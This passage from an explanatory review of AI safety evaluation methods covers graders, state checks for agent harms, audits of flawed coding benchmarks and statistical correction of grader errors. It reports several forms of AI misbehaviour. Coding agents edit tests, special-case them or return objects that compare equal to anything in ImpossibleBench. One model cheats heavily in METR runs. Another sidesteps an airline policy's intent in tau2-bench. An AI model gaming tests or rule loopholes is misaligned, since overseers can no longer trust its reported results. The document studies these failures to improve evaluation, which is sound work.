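The reward keeps rising, but the model gets worse after the first round. By round 100, the grader is right about only 14% of the answers, although the grader hasn't changed. Suppose a strict rule accepts 80% of correct answers and no wrong ones. It is right about only 94% of the starting answers, but after one round of training every answer is correct. Real training is less tidy, and a model may never produce a wrong answer that the grader accepts. But the example shows why validating a grader on answers collected before training can't establish that it will be a good reward.

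Rules used in practice also produce false positives. A unit test, for example, may accept code that handles only the cases it checks. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on unreliable verifiers, cites work on both false positives and false negatives. Xu and colleagues report in *TinyV* (2026) that reducing false negatives in verification improves training for reasoning. Helff and colleagues (2026) report that training with programmatic checks can lead to reward hacking. Rules therefore have an advantage only where they reliably reject wrong answers.

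*From Accuracy to Robustness* recommends using a rule alone when it makes few errors of either kind. Otherwise, it suggests adding a model grader to recover correct answers that the rule would reject. It also found that graders trained to output only the verdict were harder to exploit than graders that generate text to reach a verdict.

This advice is difficult to apply to alignment. A mathematics problem usually has a reference answer that researchers can check the reward against, but no short rule can decide whether a reply is harmless or honest. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* notes that most research has to infer reward hacking from later tests because the true reward for each output is unknown. The paper was able to compare the true reward with those from seven flawed verifiers, one of them a language model. It could do this because its tasks had written policies that a program can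 apply exactly, but few safety properties can be written down so completely.

A grader can also mislead researchers who use it to choose between methods. Li and colleagues' *Chain of Risk* describes tests of a technique that changes a model's internal activations to make it safer. On 20 prompts, one setting lowered the share of unsafe outputs by 65 percentage points, compared with 40 points for the setting the researchers eventually chose. When they read the outputs from the first setting, they found repetitive or off-topic text. The grader may have rated this text safe because it contained no usable harmful content, which would be correct as a rating of harm. Also measuring whether the model still answered the question would have exposed the problem without anyone reading the outputs.

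## Checks on an agent's actions and their results

Fixed rules work best for testing whether an event happened. A program can check directly whether an agent deleted a file, sent a customer's record to an outside address, or clicked inside a marked region of the screen, whereas using a keyword list to detect a refusal means inferring it from the wording. The program's result can still be wrong if it checks the wrong place, or if the event it detects isn't the harm the evaluator cares about.

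### Writing and running a state check

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an agent asked to tidy a shared folder will delete the only copy of a signed contract. A state check for this takes five steps:

1. Define the event in terms a program can test. "The agent destroys the contract" becomes "when the run ends, no file on the system has the contract's contents".
2. Build the environment, usually in a container (an isolated copy of a computer system), and record the contract's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents.
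3. Run the agent without giving it access to the script or the recorded hash.
4. Have the script search every file for that hash, and return 0 if it finds a match and 1 if it doesn't.
5. Try the script on cases with known answers. It should return 0 if nobody touches the contract, 1 if a person deletes it, and 0 if a person moves it to another folder.

The last case would reveal the common mistake of looking for the contract only in its original folder. A script that did this would report a deletion whenever the agent moved the contract to a more suitable folder.

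A record of the environment from before the run also matters. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) tested a model grader that could inspect the environment only after the agent had finished. The grader missed a deletion because it couldn't distinguish a removed file from one that had never existed. It also missed a keylogger that hadn't yet taken effect when the grader inspected the environment.

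*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a suite of 300 agent tasks, keeps all grading material out of the environment until the agent stops, so the agent can't use the check as a guide. It then scores the run from a record of the agent's actions, logs kept by the services the agent used, and a snapshot of the final state.

Some rule-based benchmarks check an agent's actions, and others check the results. Li and colleagues catalogue 40 agent safety benchmarks, including InjecAgent, which checks whether the agent called an attacker's tool, and AgentDojo, which checks the state of the environment. Of the 40, 16 assess single actions and 10 assess the outcome of the whole task. Most of the rest assess patterns of behaviour over many scenarios, which are harder to reduce to a single event.

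### How well the checks agree with people

*OpenComputer* (2026) tests agents that operate desktop software. People judged whether agents had completed each of 120 tasks. Hard-coded checks matched the human verdict on 113 tasks and a model grader matched it on 95, but the checks read the application's exact state, while the grader worked from screenshots. The tasks also measure competence rather than safety.

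Setia and colleagues kept the grader model the same and changed only its evidence. One version read the transcript of the agent's run, and the other inspected the environment with read-only tools.

| Tasks | Confirmed harms | Found from the transcript | Found from the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files and shell commands | 44 | 30 | 39 |
| Web browser | 22 | 5 | 21 |
| General computer use | 61 | 41 | 39 |

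People labelled the general computer tasks from transcripts, which may favour the grader that also read transcripts. In the other two groups of tasks, inspecting the environment worked much better than reading transcripts. So much of a state check's advantage may come from examining results, which a model can also do, rather than from following a fixed rule.

Ye and colleagues found that a plain model grader missed 12 of 27 safety violations that their full system detected. Their system sets a run's score to zero if a tool call or log entry matches one of 125 forbidden actions. The comparison can show only what the grader missed, because the 27 violations are limited to those the system detected.

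### A script and a model grader on the same runs

*OPENAGENTSAFETY* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) scores each run with both a script and a language model. Its 356 tasks give an agent a real file system, command line and browser, and often have it exchange messages with simulated colleagues. For each task, a script checks the final state for a specified harm, such as a leaked document. Separately, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reads the transcript and classifies whether the agent behaved safely, attempted the unsafe act, completed it, or never got far enough to attempt it.

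The rates below leave out runs of the last kind. The final column is calculated from the other three.

| Model | Unsafe by script | Unsafe by grader | Script found harm, grader said safe | Unsafe by grader only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 32.3% | 72.7% | 6.6% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32.4% | 62.2% | 6.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o | 32.6% | 65.8% | 5.7% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.8% | 62.8% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
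| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 32.9% | 51.2% | 9.2% | 27.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.1% | 49.1% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5 | 52.2% | 52.6% | 13.8% | 14.2% |

The script and the grader give Claude Sonnet 4 the same unsafe rate, but they disagree on 30% of its runs. In half of those, the script found harm that the grader missed, and in the other half only the grader marked the run unsafe. Vijayvargiya and colleagues count only the first kind when they call disagreements rare. Even by that count, the grader missed 17% to 31% of the harms the script found, depending on the model. Many of these involved security or credentials, where the harmful change can be a small detail in a long transcript.

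A script that checks the final state misses attempts that fail. If an agent tries to send a confidential document to the wrong person but can't log in to the file server, the final state shows no violation. The script also misses harm that depends on what a text means. In one task, GPT-4o wrote a memo that recommended firing an employee and cited her maternity leave as a reason. A script can confirm that the memo exists but can't detect that its reasoning is discriminatory.

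The script and the grader rank the seven models in nearly opposite orders. o3-mini is the safest by the script and the least safe by the grader, probably because it is less competent. It seems to have attempted more harmful acts but completed fewer of them. When the grader called a run unsafe, the script confirmed harm 73% of the time for GPT-5 but only 35% of the time for o3-mini. A low rate of harmful outcomes may therefore rise as a model becomes more capable, even if its willingness to do harm stays the same. Of the 40 benchmarks that Li and colleagues catalogued, 24 can't detect this because they measure safety without measuring whether the agent can do useful work, so an agent that crashes immediately would pass.

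Combining the script and the grader still gives a much lower unsafe rate than expert review. Two experts labelled a random sample of GPT-4o's runs and judged 72% of them unsafe, compared with 36% for the grader. Adding the harms that only the script found raises the automatic rate across all GPT-4o's runs to about 39%. One cause of the gap is that the grader classified 42% of the sampled runs as never reaching the dangerous point, compared with 21% for the experts. The published script rates have the same weakness because they exclude runs that the grader classified this way.

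The 94% agreement rate is only between the two experts, but Li and colleagues cite it as an achievement of combining scripts with a model grader.

### When the agent takes another route

A script detects only the ways of causing harm that its programmer anticipated. Setia and colleagues describe a check that looks for a stolen file in one destination and reports nothing if the agent saves it under a different name. When they gave agents harmful goals without naming a target, the benchmark's own checks caught one of the four resulting harms, while graders that could inspect the environment caught all four.

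Broader rules can wrongly flag correct actions as faults. *trajectory-judge* (2026) describes eight rules for finding faults in records of agents' actions. They caught every fault of four types and none of two others. An extra rule requiring steps in a set order caught all 50 faults of one missing type, with no false alarms on the clean test records. It then flagged 27 of 47 agent runs that the original rules had passed. Some of those runs may contain real faults, but an agent can often do a task correctly in more than one order.

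Setia and colleagues suggest running a model grader once over a set of tasks to find routes that the scripts miss, then writing new scripts for those routes. Later evaluations can then use only the scripts, which are cheaper to run. A new agent may still find a route that none of the scripts cover.

### Dividing the work

*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether harmless "skills", reusable instructions for tasks such as editing and publishing an image, make agents more likely to carry out harmful requests. Fixed rules handle violations that a program can verify from a tool's inputs, its results or a change in the environment. A model grader handles cases that depend on the meaning of the request or action, or on the content affected. The grader isn't told whether the agent had skills, so that knowledge can't bias its verdict.

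Both methods check the actions an agent carries out along the way as well as the final result. In their data, 50 of the 151 harmful requests that agents had handled safely without skills led to an unsafe action when the agents had skills. In 24 of those 50 runs, the agent never achieved the harmful goal, so a check on the goal alone would have missed them. Neither method counts actions that a safeguard blocks, so an evaluator interested in what an agent is willing to do would need to count those separately.

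*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed rule to score 50 of its 300 tasks. In these tasks, a misleading pop-up appears, and the rule uses the coordinates of the agent's click to determine whether it chose to trust the pop-up. A model grader scores the other 250 using written descriptions of the harmful actions. Visiting a phishing site counts as safe unless the agent enters personal information. This standard makes the verdict clearer but doesn't count carelessness that did no damage.

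Evaluators should probably not let a model decide which criteria to score with a fixed rule. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) reports that models agree on the obvious cases and make the same mistakes on the difficult ones, often classifying criteria that need judgement as ones a program can check. The evidence for agents comes from 24 criteria in one credit system, so the size of the problem is uncertain. It is better to try writing the check and run it on cases where the correct result is known.

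Evaluators then have to combine the verdicts from the transcript and the environment. Flagging a run if either showed harm found 109 of Setia and colleagues' 127 confirmed harms, compared with 76 from transcripts alone and 99 from the environment alone. But on the general computer tasks, it also wrongly flagged 15 of 86 harmless runs, compared with 6 using transcripts alone. If only 10 of 1,000 runs were harmful, the same error rates would give about 8 correct flags and 170 false ones, so evaluators would have to review the flags before reporting a rate of harm.

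Giving one grader both the transcript and the environment did not solve this. On the general computer tasks, that grader made about half as many tool calls as the one with only the environment, apparently because it relied on the transcript instead of investigating. It also found fewer harms than the two separate graders found between them.

### A forbidden file changed with permission

Some actions are harmful only when done without permission. Suppose an agent is preparing invoices, and its instructions forbid changes to a file of contractors' hourly rates. It notices that the file lists one contractor's rate as £40, but the rate in the signed contract is £45. A simple state check compares the file's hash before and after the run and reports a violation if the two hashes differ.

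| What the agent does | Hash check | Reasonable verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the error and leaves the file alone | No violation | Safe |
| Corrects the rate without asking | Violation | Violation |
| Asks the finance manager, who approves the correction, then makes it | Violation | Safe |
| Gets the same approval, but also raises another contractor's rate | Violation | Violation |
| Tries to change the rate without asking, but lacks access | No violation | Attempted violation |

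If 20 of 100 runs change the file and 12 of those changes are approved and correctly made, the check reports a violation rate of 20% when the true rate is 8%. It also penalises models that ask permission and then do what the manager wants.

To pass the third run and fail the fourth, a rule can store the exact change that the manager approved, apply it to a copy of the original file, and compare the result with the file at the end of the run. It must also check that the approval came before the change. A rule that ignored every change after an approval would pass both runs. Catching the fifth run requires a log of denied attempts to write to the file.

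*HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with an airline booking. An agent's change to the booking database is authorised only if the agent first gets the customer's consent. The final database may look the same either way, so the scorer also needs a record of the conversation.

The revised rule still works only if someone clearly approved the action and had the right to do so. If the manager writes "fix whatever looks wrong", a person or model has to decide what that covers. In one OpenAgentSafety task, a recently fired employee explicitly asks the agent to make a company's code repository public, but has no right to approve this.

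Permission may not make an action safe. The grading prompt in *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) covers two separate questions: whether the agent stayed within its permitted scope, and whether its actions were unsafe even if the user requested them. For example, a manager could approve an illegally low pay rate. A rule can verify that the agent entered the approved rate, but judging whether doing so was unsafe requires knowledge of employment law.

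### Tests that contradict the instructions

Evaluators can sometimes design a task so that a simple result reveals a complicated behaviour. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) wanted to measure how often coding agents exploit unit tests instead of following instructions. Reading each solution for signs of a shortcut is slow and error-prone, so they altered the tests to contradict the written task.

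The researchers altered the tests in two ways so that no correct solution could pass. One method changes a single expected answer, so that a function which should return 2 for some input has to return 3. The other keeps the original test and adds a contradictory one, so the function has to return both 2 and 3 for the same input. The agents' instructions give the written task priority over the tests, forbid editing the tests and tell the agent to stop if it finds a faulty one, so passing counts as cheating. Some agents edited the tests anyway. Others wrote code that recognised the test, counted how often it had been called, or returned an object that compared as equal to anything.

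A language model made the alterations, and Zhong and colleagues checked those for SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software projects. The accepted repair and the unrepaired program both had to fail the altered tests. This removed 8.8% of the single changes and 3.4% of the contradictions. (Ordinary unit tests can also reject correct work by accident.)

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of short programming problems with one changed answer. On short problems with contradictory tests, the two loosest prompts gave GPT-5 a cheating rate above 85%, while the strictest gave 1%. The rate therefore measures how often a model cheats under particular instructions, rather than a fixed tendency to cheat.

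The contradictory tests give stronger evidence, because an agent that sees only one changed answer might honestly treat the test as a clarification of a vague task. Zhong and colleagues also found that when they hid the tests, a few solutions still passed, mostly because the agent had written them to handle unexpected cases. When the agent can read the tests, a pass is therefore very good evidence of a shortcut, but it doesn't prove that the agent intended to cheat. A failure doesn't prove honesty either, because the agent may have tried a shortcut that didn't work.

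The design also provides labels for testing model graders. Two Claude models looked for cheating in transcripts of agents that had passed the altered tests. They caught 86% to 89% of it on short problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. In one case, an agent justified code that contradicted the task by citing compatibility with older software, and the grader accepted the explanation. The explanation did not affect the unit test, which only ran the code.

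### Simpler objectives and what they leave out

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) makes a general case for tests like these, though it discusses attacks on language models rather than agents. A typical study collects many kinds of harmful request, runs an attack that tries to make the model agree to them, and has a model grader decide whether the replies are harmful. Choices at each stage can change the result, so a new attack may score higher than an old one because it is better, because the requests are easier, or because the grader has changed.

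One proposal is to study smaller problems separately. A test could check only whether an attack makes a model print a slur. Another could use a model trained to withhold a key unless it receives a secret input. A program can search the output for the slur or the key, so neither test needs a model grader. In the second test, researchers also know that some input reveals the key, so an attack that fails to find one was too weak. When an attack fails on an ordinary harmful request, they can't tell whether the attack was weak or the model is secure.

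Schwinn and colleagues also set out the main objection, that progress on a simplified problem may not carry over to the real one. Image classifiers that resisted tiny changes to individual pixels sometimes failed when the colours changed. People found that putting a harmful request in the past tense could get past a model's safeguards, a weakness that automatic attacks had not revealed. Simple tests could therefore give developers false confidence. Schwinn and colleagues present their proposal as an addition to realistic tests.

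The objection is weak when a researcher only wants to know which of two attacks is better at a defined task, but much stronger when a developer uses the result to describe a model's safety. OpenAI makes the same point in its warning about its planted-string test of GPT-6 Astra, described at the start.

Li and colleagues give some evidence that such results can transfer poorly. They ran twelve models on four agent safety benchmarks and measured how far the rankings agreed, on a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. Agreement was 0.10, no better than chance, so a good result on one benchmark was almost no help in predicting a model's rank on the others. Two of the benchmarks use fixed rules, one uses human-written rubrics and one uses a model grader. The benchmarks also test different risks in different environments, so the scoring methods may not be the cause of the low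 agreement.

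## Audits of tests that failed correct answers

When benchmarks disagree about a model, someone has to check how individual tasks were scored. Several teams have done this for coding and agent benchmarks, usually because strong models kept failing the same tasks. They found that faulty tests caused many of the failures.

Most of these benchmarks measure what a model can do rather than whether it behaves well, but developers also use the scores in safety decisions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for judging how dangerous a model's abilities are and what safeguards it needs. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) describes software engineering ability as a key part of the framework's "Medium" risk level for model autonomy. When METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be low-risk, it likewise considered the length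 of software task the model could complete.

A test that rejects correct solutions can make a dangerous model look safe. Suppose a developer adds safeguards once a model solves half the tasks in a benchmark, but 30% of the tasks have tests that no correct solution can pass. A model able to solve 60% of the tasks would score 42%, and the developer would release it without the safeguards.

### SWE-bench Verified

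SWE-bench takes its tasks from the public history of open-source software projects. The model gets a description of a problem and the code from before the project fixed it, and has to write a patch (a set of changes to the code). The model succeeds if the patched code passes two sets of hidden unit tests. One set comes from the project's own fix and checks that the problem is solved, and the other checks that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

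The people who wrote the tests for the repair did not intend them to grade other solutions. In one task, the description states only that a library ignores a setting called "copy", but to pass, the patch must produce a warning with particular wording. The project's developers agreed on that wording in a discussion that the model can't see, so the unit test in effect requires an exact match to a sentence missing from the task description.

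In 2024, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI removed it if any of them found a serious problem. The developers flagged unfair tests in 61.1% of tasks and vague descriptions in 38.3%, and the screening removed 68.3% of the tasks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks. GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. The new set contains fewer long tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the original tests had understated the model's ability.

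Even this strict screening let many flawed tasks through. By early 2026 the best scores had levelled off at about 80%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they raised. The reviewers found material flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks.

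| Flaw | Share of the 138 audited tasks | Number of tasks | Share of all 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests demand unstated implementation details | 35.5% | 49 | 9.8% |
| Tests check for features nobody asked for | 18.8% | 26 | 5.2% |
| Other problems | 5.1% | 7 | 1.4% |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 | 16.4% |

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model often failed, and flawed tests are more likely there. If the reviewers were right, at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks (16%) are flawed, and that minimum assumes the other 362 are all sound. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the rate at only 5% to 10%, partly because the projects' maintainers had accepted the original repairs. Their acceptance is good evidence that the repairs work, but tests written around one working repair can still reject another.

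One task asks for a change to pylint, a program that checks Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. If a patch solves the problem with a function of any other name, the tests crash before they check what the patch does. Another task comes from a repair that fixed three bugs, and its tests cover all three although the description covers only one.

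Models sometimes pass flawed tasks anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one require an `edit_only` parameter that the task description doesn't ask for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI also got models from three companies to reproduce details of the original fixes from memory.

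Memorised answers make it hard to correct a score. Suppose a model passes 400 of the 500 tasks, or 80%. If it failed all 82 flawed tasks, removing them would raise its score to 400/418, or 96%. If it passed 31 of them from memory, its score would rise only to 369/418, or 88%. It may also have remembered answers to some of the sound tasks. In that case even 88% is too high, and checking the tests would not reveal it.

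### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew the recommendation five months later, in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes its audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter examined each task's instructions and tests, along with models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two groups then reviewed the flagged tasks:

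- AI agents that could run the code investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. They identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five software engineers reviewed each task. They identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. OpenAI sorts the flaws into four types. Overly strict tests require details that the prompt doesn't specify. Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that a model couldn't reasonably infer. Misleading prompts point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests. Low-coverage tests check so little that an incomplete solution can pass.

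In one task, the model must write code that formats entries in a table of contents. The prompt's examples begin with one space, but the hidden tests require two, so a model that follows the prompt exactly fails.

The 30% includes tasks with low-coverage tests, which can pass wrong answers, so it is not the share of tasks on which models fail unfairly. The engineers chose low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents chose it in 4.1%. Models also pass many broken tasks. The best pass rate was 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, about 512 are sound, so the best model must have passed at least 75 broken ones. Lenient tests, lucky guesses, memory and copying could all have contributed. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark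 after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' commit histories, the public records of past changes.

Both groups of reviewers saw only flagged tasks, so the audit can't show how often they would call an ordinary task broken, or how many flaws the filter missed in the other 445 tasks. "Not broken" was not the engineers' most common label for any of the 286 tasks. Perhaps the filter was very good, or perhaps people tend to find flaws in a task when they know it is under suspicion. OpenAI tried to limit this bias by having the engineers form their own view before they read the filter's analysis. Including some unflagged tasks would have tested for it.

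OpenAI published its reviewers' labels after the 2024 screening but not after either of the 2026 audits, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. Other researchers therefore can't check the 2026 verdicts or recalculate old scores with the broken tasks removed. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to come with an audit trail that lists what reviewers found and removed, and gives a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

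### Regrading CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench gives an agent the code and data from a published scientific paper and asks it to run the code and answer questions about the results. In December 2025, the benchmark's developers reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that Claude Opus 4.5's score had more than doubled within days. Two separate changes explain the rise.

| Agent software | Grading | Score |
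|---|---|---|
| The developers' own | Original | 42% |
| Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool | Original | 78% |
| Claude Code | Corrected by hand | 95% |

The same model gained the first 36 points because it completed more tasks with software that suited it better, not because of the scoring rule. The same change of software lowered the score of an older model, Opus 4.1, from 51% to 42%.

The other 17 points came from grading errors. Some tasks had more than one valid interpretation, and the scorer accepted only one. In others, the tolerance for numerical answers was too tight. The developers had run each task by hand three times and calculated a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of a further run. For three runs, the standard formula is:

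mean ± 4.3 × s × √(1 + 1/3)

The range extends about 5s on each side of the mean, where s is the standard deviation. If the three runs give 0.71, 0.72 and 0.73, s is 0.01 and any answer from about 0.67 to 0.77 passes. If all three give exactly 0.72, s is 0 and an answer of 0.7200001 fails.

The developers regraded eight of Opus 4.5's answers as correct and dropped one task because its dataset was no longer online. Scores on the leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, go up in steps that imply 45 tasks, which means Opus 4.5's original score corresponds to ten failures. That would leave one real failure, but the developers count two, so the published figures are inconsistent by one task.

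These errors were much harder to notice when the benchmark was new, because the best agents scored about 20% and so failed about 36 of the 45 tasks. Even if all nine faulty tasks had been among those 36, three quarters of the failures would have been real. As agents improve, faulty tasks account for a larger share of the remaining failures. *TruthfulQA*'s word-matching metric, described earlier, has a similar weakness.

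The leaderboard gives a hand-corrected score only for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code. Comparing that 95% with the 62% that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored with Claude Code would exaggerate the difference between the two models, because nobody had rechecked Sonnet's failures by hand.

### A route the scoring had not foreseen

Reviewers can usually agree that 0.7200001 is close enough to 0.72. They had a harder case in τ²-bench, a test in which a model handles simulated customers under a company's written policy. The policy in the airline section forbids changes to basic economy bookings, and the scoring expects the model to refuse them. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that the model found two ways to help these customers:

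- It cancelled the booking and made a new one for the desired date, on the grounds that this was not a "modification".
- It moved the customer to a higher cabin, which the policy allows, and then changed the flight, which the policy allows for that cabin. It could then move the customer back down.

Anthropic has described this behaviour in two ways. Its launch announcement, quoted in dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025), calls the upgrade route "insightful (and legitimate)". On this reading, the model read the rules carefully and helped a customer within them, so it should have passed. The system card is more critical, describing the result as one that "the policy was designed to prevent" and the behaviour as following the letter of an instruction but not its spirit.

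Upgrading a basic economy ticket so that the flight can be changed is fairly easy to defend as valid help when the customer pays for the upgrade and keeps it, since the airline has then sold a changeable ticket at its normal price. The defense is weak when the model moves the customer back to basic economy afterwards, because the upgrade then served only to get around the rule. A state check that looked only for a changed flight would treat both cases the same. Only the airline could say for certain what it meant to allow. When Anthropic rewrote the policy to say it was meant to prevent any path to a modification, the model stopped using these routes. This suggests that the model follows a clearly stated purpose, but it doesn't show that the original purpose was unclear to it.

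Anthropic also produced a corrected version of the airline section, which changes how the three models compare.

| Model | Original version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 77.9% |

The corrections cover several problems with the tasks and grading, so the loopholes account for only part of the increase. A footnote in the system card gives Opus 4.5's original score as 67.9%. Opus 4.5 tied with Sonnet 4.5 before the corrections and led it by ten points afterwards. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that result, though it sent its changes to the benchmark's creators. Anthropic advises against using the airline section to compare models or measure whether they follow policies.

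If the critical reading is right, it was correct to fail the model in a test of policy compliance, and an audit that changed those failures to passes would hide a real problem. Wrongly passing an answer in a test of good behaviour makes a model look safer than it is, whereas wrongly failing one in a coding test understates the model's ability.

### What an audit of failures misses

An audit that re-examines only failures can raise a score but never lower it. Suppose a model attempts 100 coding tasks, with these results:

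| | Tests pass | Tests fail |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 54 | 6 |
| Wrong solution | 10 | 30 |

Suppose a model correctly solves 60 of 100 tasks, but the tests pass 64 of its solutions. An auditor who reads only the 36 failures will find 6 correct solutions and raise the score to 70, which is further from the true score of 60. To correct the score, the auditor would also have to read the passes and find the 10 wrong solutions.

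*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post published the day after OpenAI first recommended that benchmark, describes using Claude to audit 100 of its tasks, chosen at random regardless of whether models tended to fail them. It lists lenient tests among the most common problems. For example, one task asks for a way to register on a website without an email address, but both of its tests supply one, so they never check the new feature. In another task, the tests wrongly expect an "is not one of" comparison to return false for the value 3 and a list that doesn't contain 3.

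METR has done two audits that included passing answers. In the *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects and passed the hidden tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then read 15 of the patches and judged that the projects could not accept any of them without substantial further work.

| Problem found by the reviewers | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
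|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

The tests classified 14 of the 15 patches correctly if a pass means that the main function works. If a pass means that the project can use the patch as it stands, all four passes are false positives. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of those four, though the sample is tiny.

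The second, much larger audit was METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), in which four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches written by AI. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, without being told which were which, and would have accepted only 68% of those. METR treats this as the highest rate a patch writer could expect, so it divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were still 24 percentage points below their test scores on average, and about half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to accept.

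Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, so the tests had missed a real fault. Maintainers rejected others for their style, which matters to a project but much less to a safety team. Someone who uses a model to write malware needs code that works, even if it is untidy. The acceptance rate could therefore understate a dangerous ability even where the test score overstates it. METR doesn't present the gap between the two as a limit on what the models can do, because each model had only one attempt and no feedback.

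The maintainers also read 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected an acceptable patch. This result and OpenAI's 59.4% measure different things, and neither gives the share of correct solutions that the tests reject. OpenAI's reviewers looked for unfair tests, but a patch that fails an unfair test can also be wrong. The maintainers judged whether they would accept a particular patch, and they were strict even with human work. METR's 31 patches were also not a random sample.

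Some passes are invalid because the model cheated. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the estimate is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success. Excluding the runs with cheating would have removed data from some of the most informative tasks.

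## Correcting scores with a human-labelled sample

Audits like these correct a score one task at a time. When a grader has scored thousands of outputs, an evaluator can instead have people label a small random sample, measure the grader's errors on it, and use those error rates to correct the overall rate, though the grader's labels on individual outputs don't change. Most recent research on this method concerns model graders, but it works equally well for a keyword list because it requires only a yes-or-no score.

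### Working back from the flagged rate

A grader that looks for misbehaviour flags some replies correctly and some by mistake. If θ is the true rate of misbehaviour, then:

flagged rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimate, published in 1978 as a way to work out how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model graders and gives a confidence interval that accounts for chance variation in both the graded outputs and the human-labelled sample.

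Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.75 flags 36% of replies. The true rate of misbehaviour is (0.36 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.75 − 1), or 0.11/0.65, which is about 17%. As a check, 1,000 replies with 169 true cases would produce 152 correct flags and 208 false ones, or 360 in all.

This grader overstates true rates below 71% and understates those above it. Most misbehaviour that safety evaluations test for is much rarer than 71%, so false positives usually matter more than misses.

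The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags at random. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the other figures, and the corrected rate can even be negative.

### Why each model needs its own correction

Two models each misbehave in 10% of cases, and the grader's sensitivity is 0.90 for both. Its specificity is 0.75 on the first model's replies and 0.95 on the second's, perhaps because the first model tends to refuse and then explain the danger. The flagged rates are:

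- First model: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.25 = 31.5%
- Second model: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 13.5%

The first model appears more than twice as bad, although the two behave equally well.

Correcting each model's rate with its own specificity gives 10% for both. But an evaluator might pool the two samples to save on labelling and use the average specificity of 0.85. The corrected rates would then be 22% and −2%, so the false gap would grow from 18 points to 24. The pooled correction subtracts the same amount from both rates and then divides by a J of 0.75, which widens any gap between them.

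### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a correction that doesn't estimate sensitivity or specificity. It takes the grader's average score on the unlabelled outputs and subtracts the grader's average error on the labelled ones:

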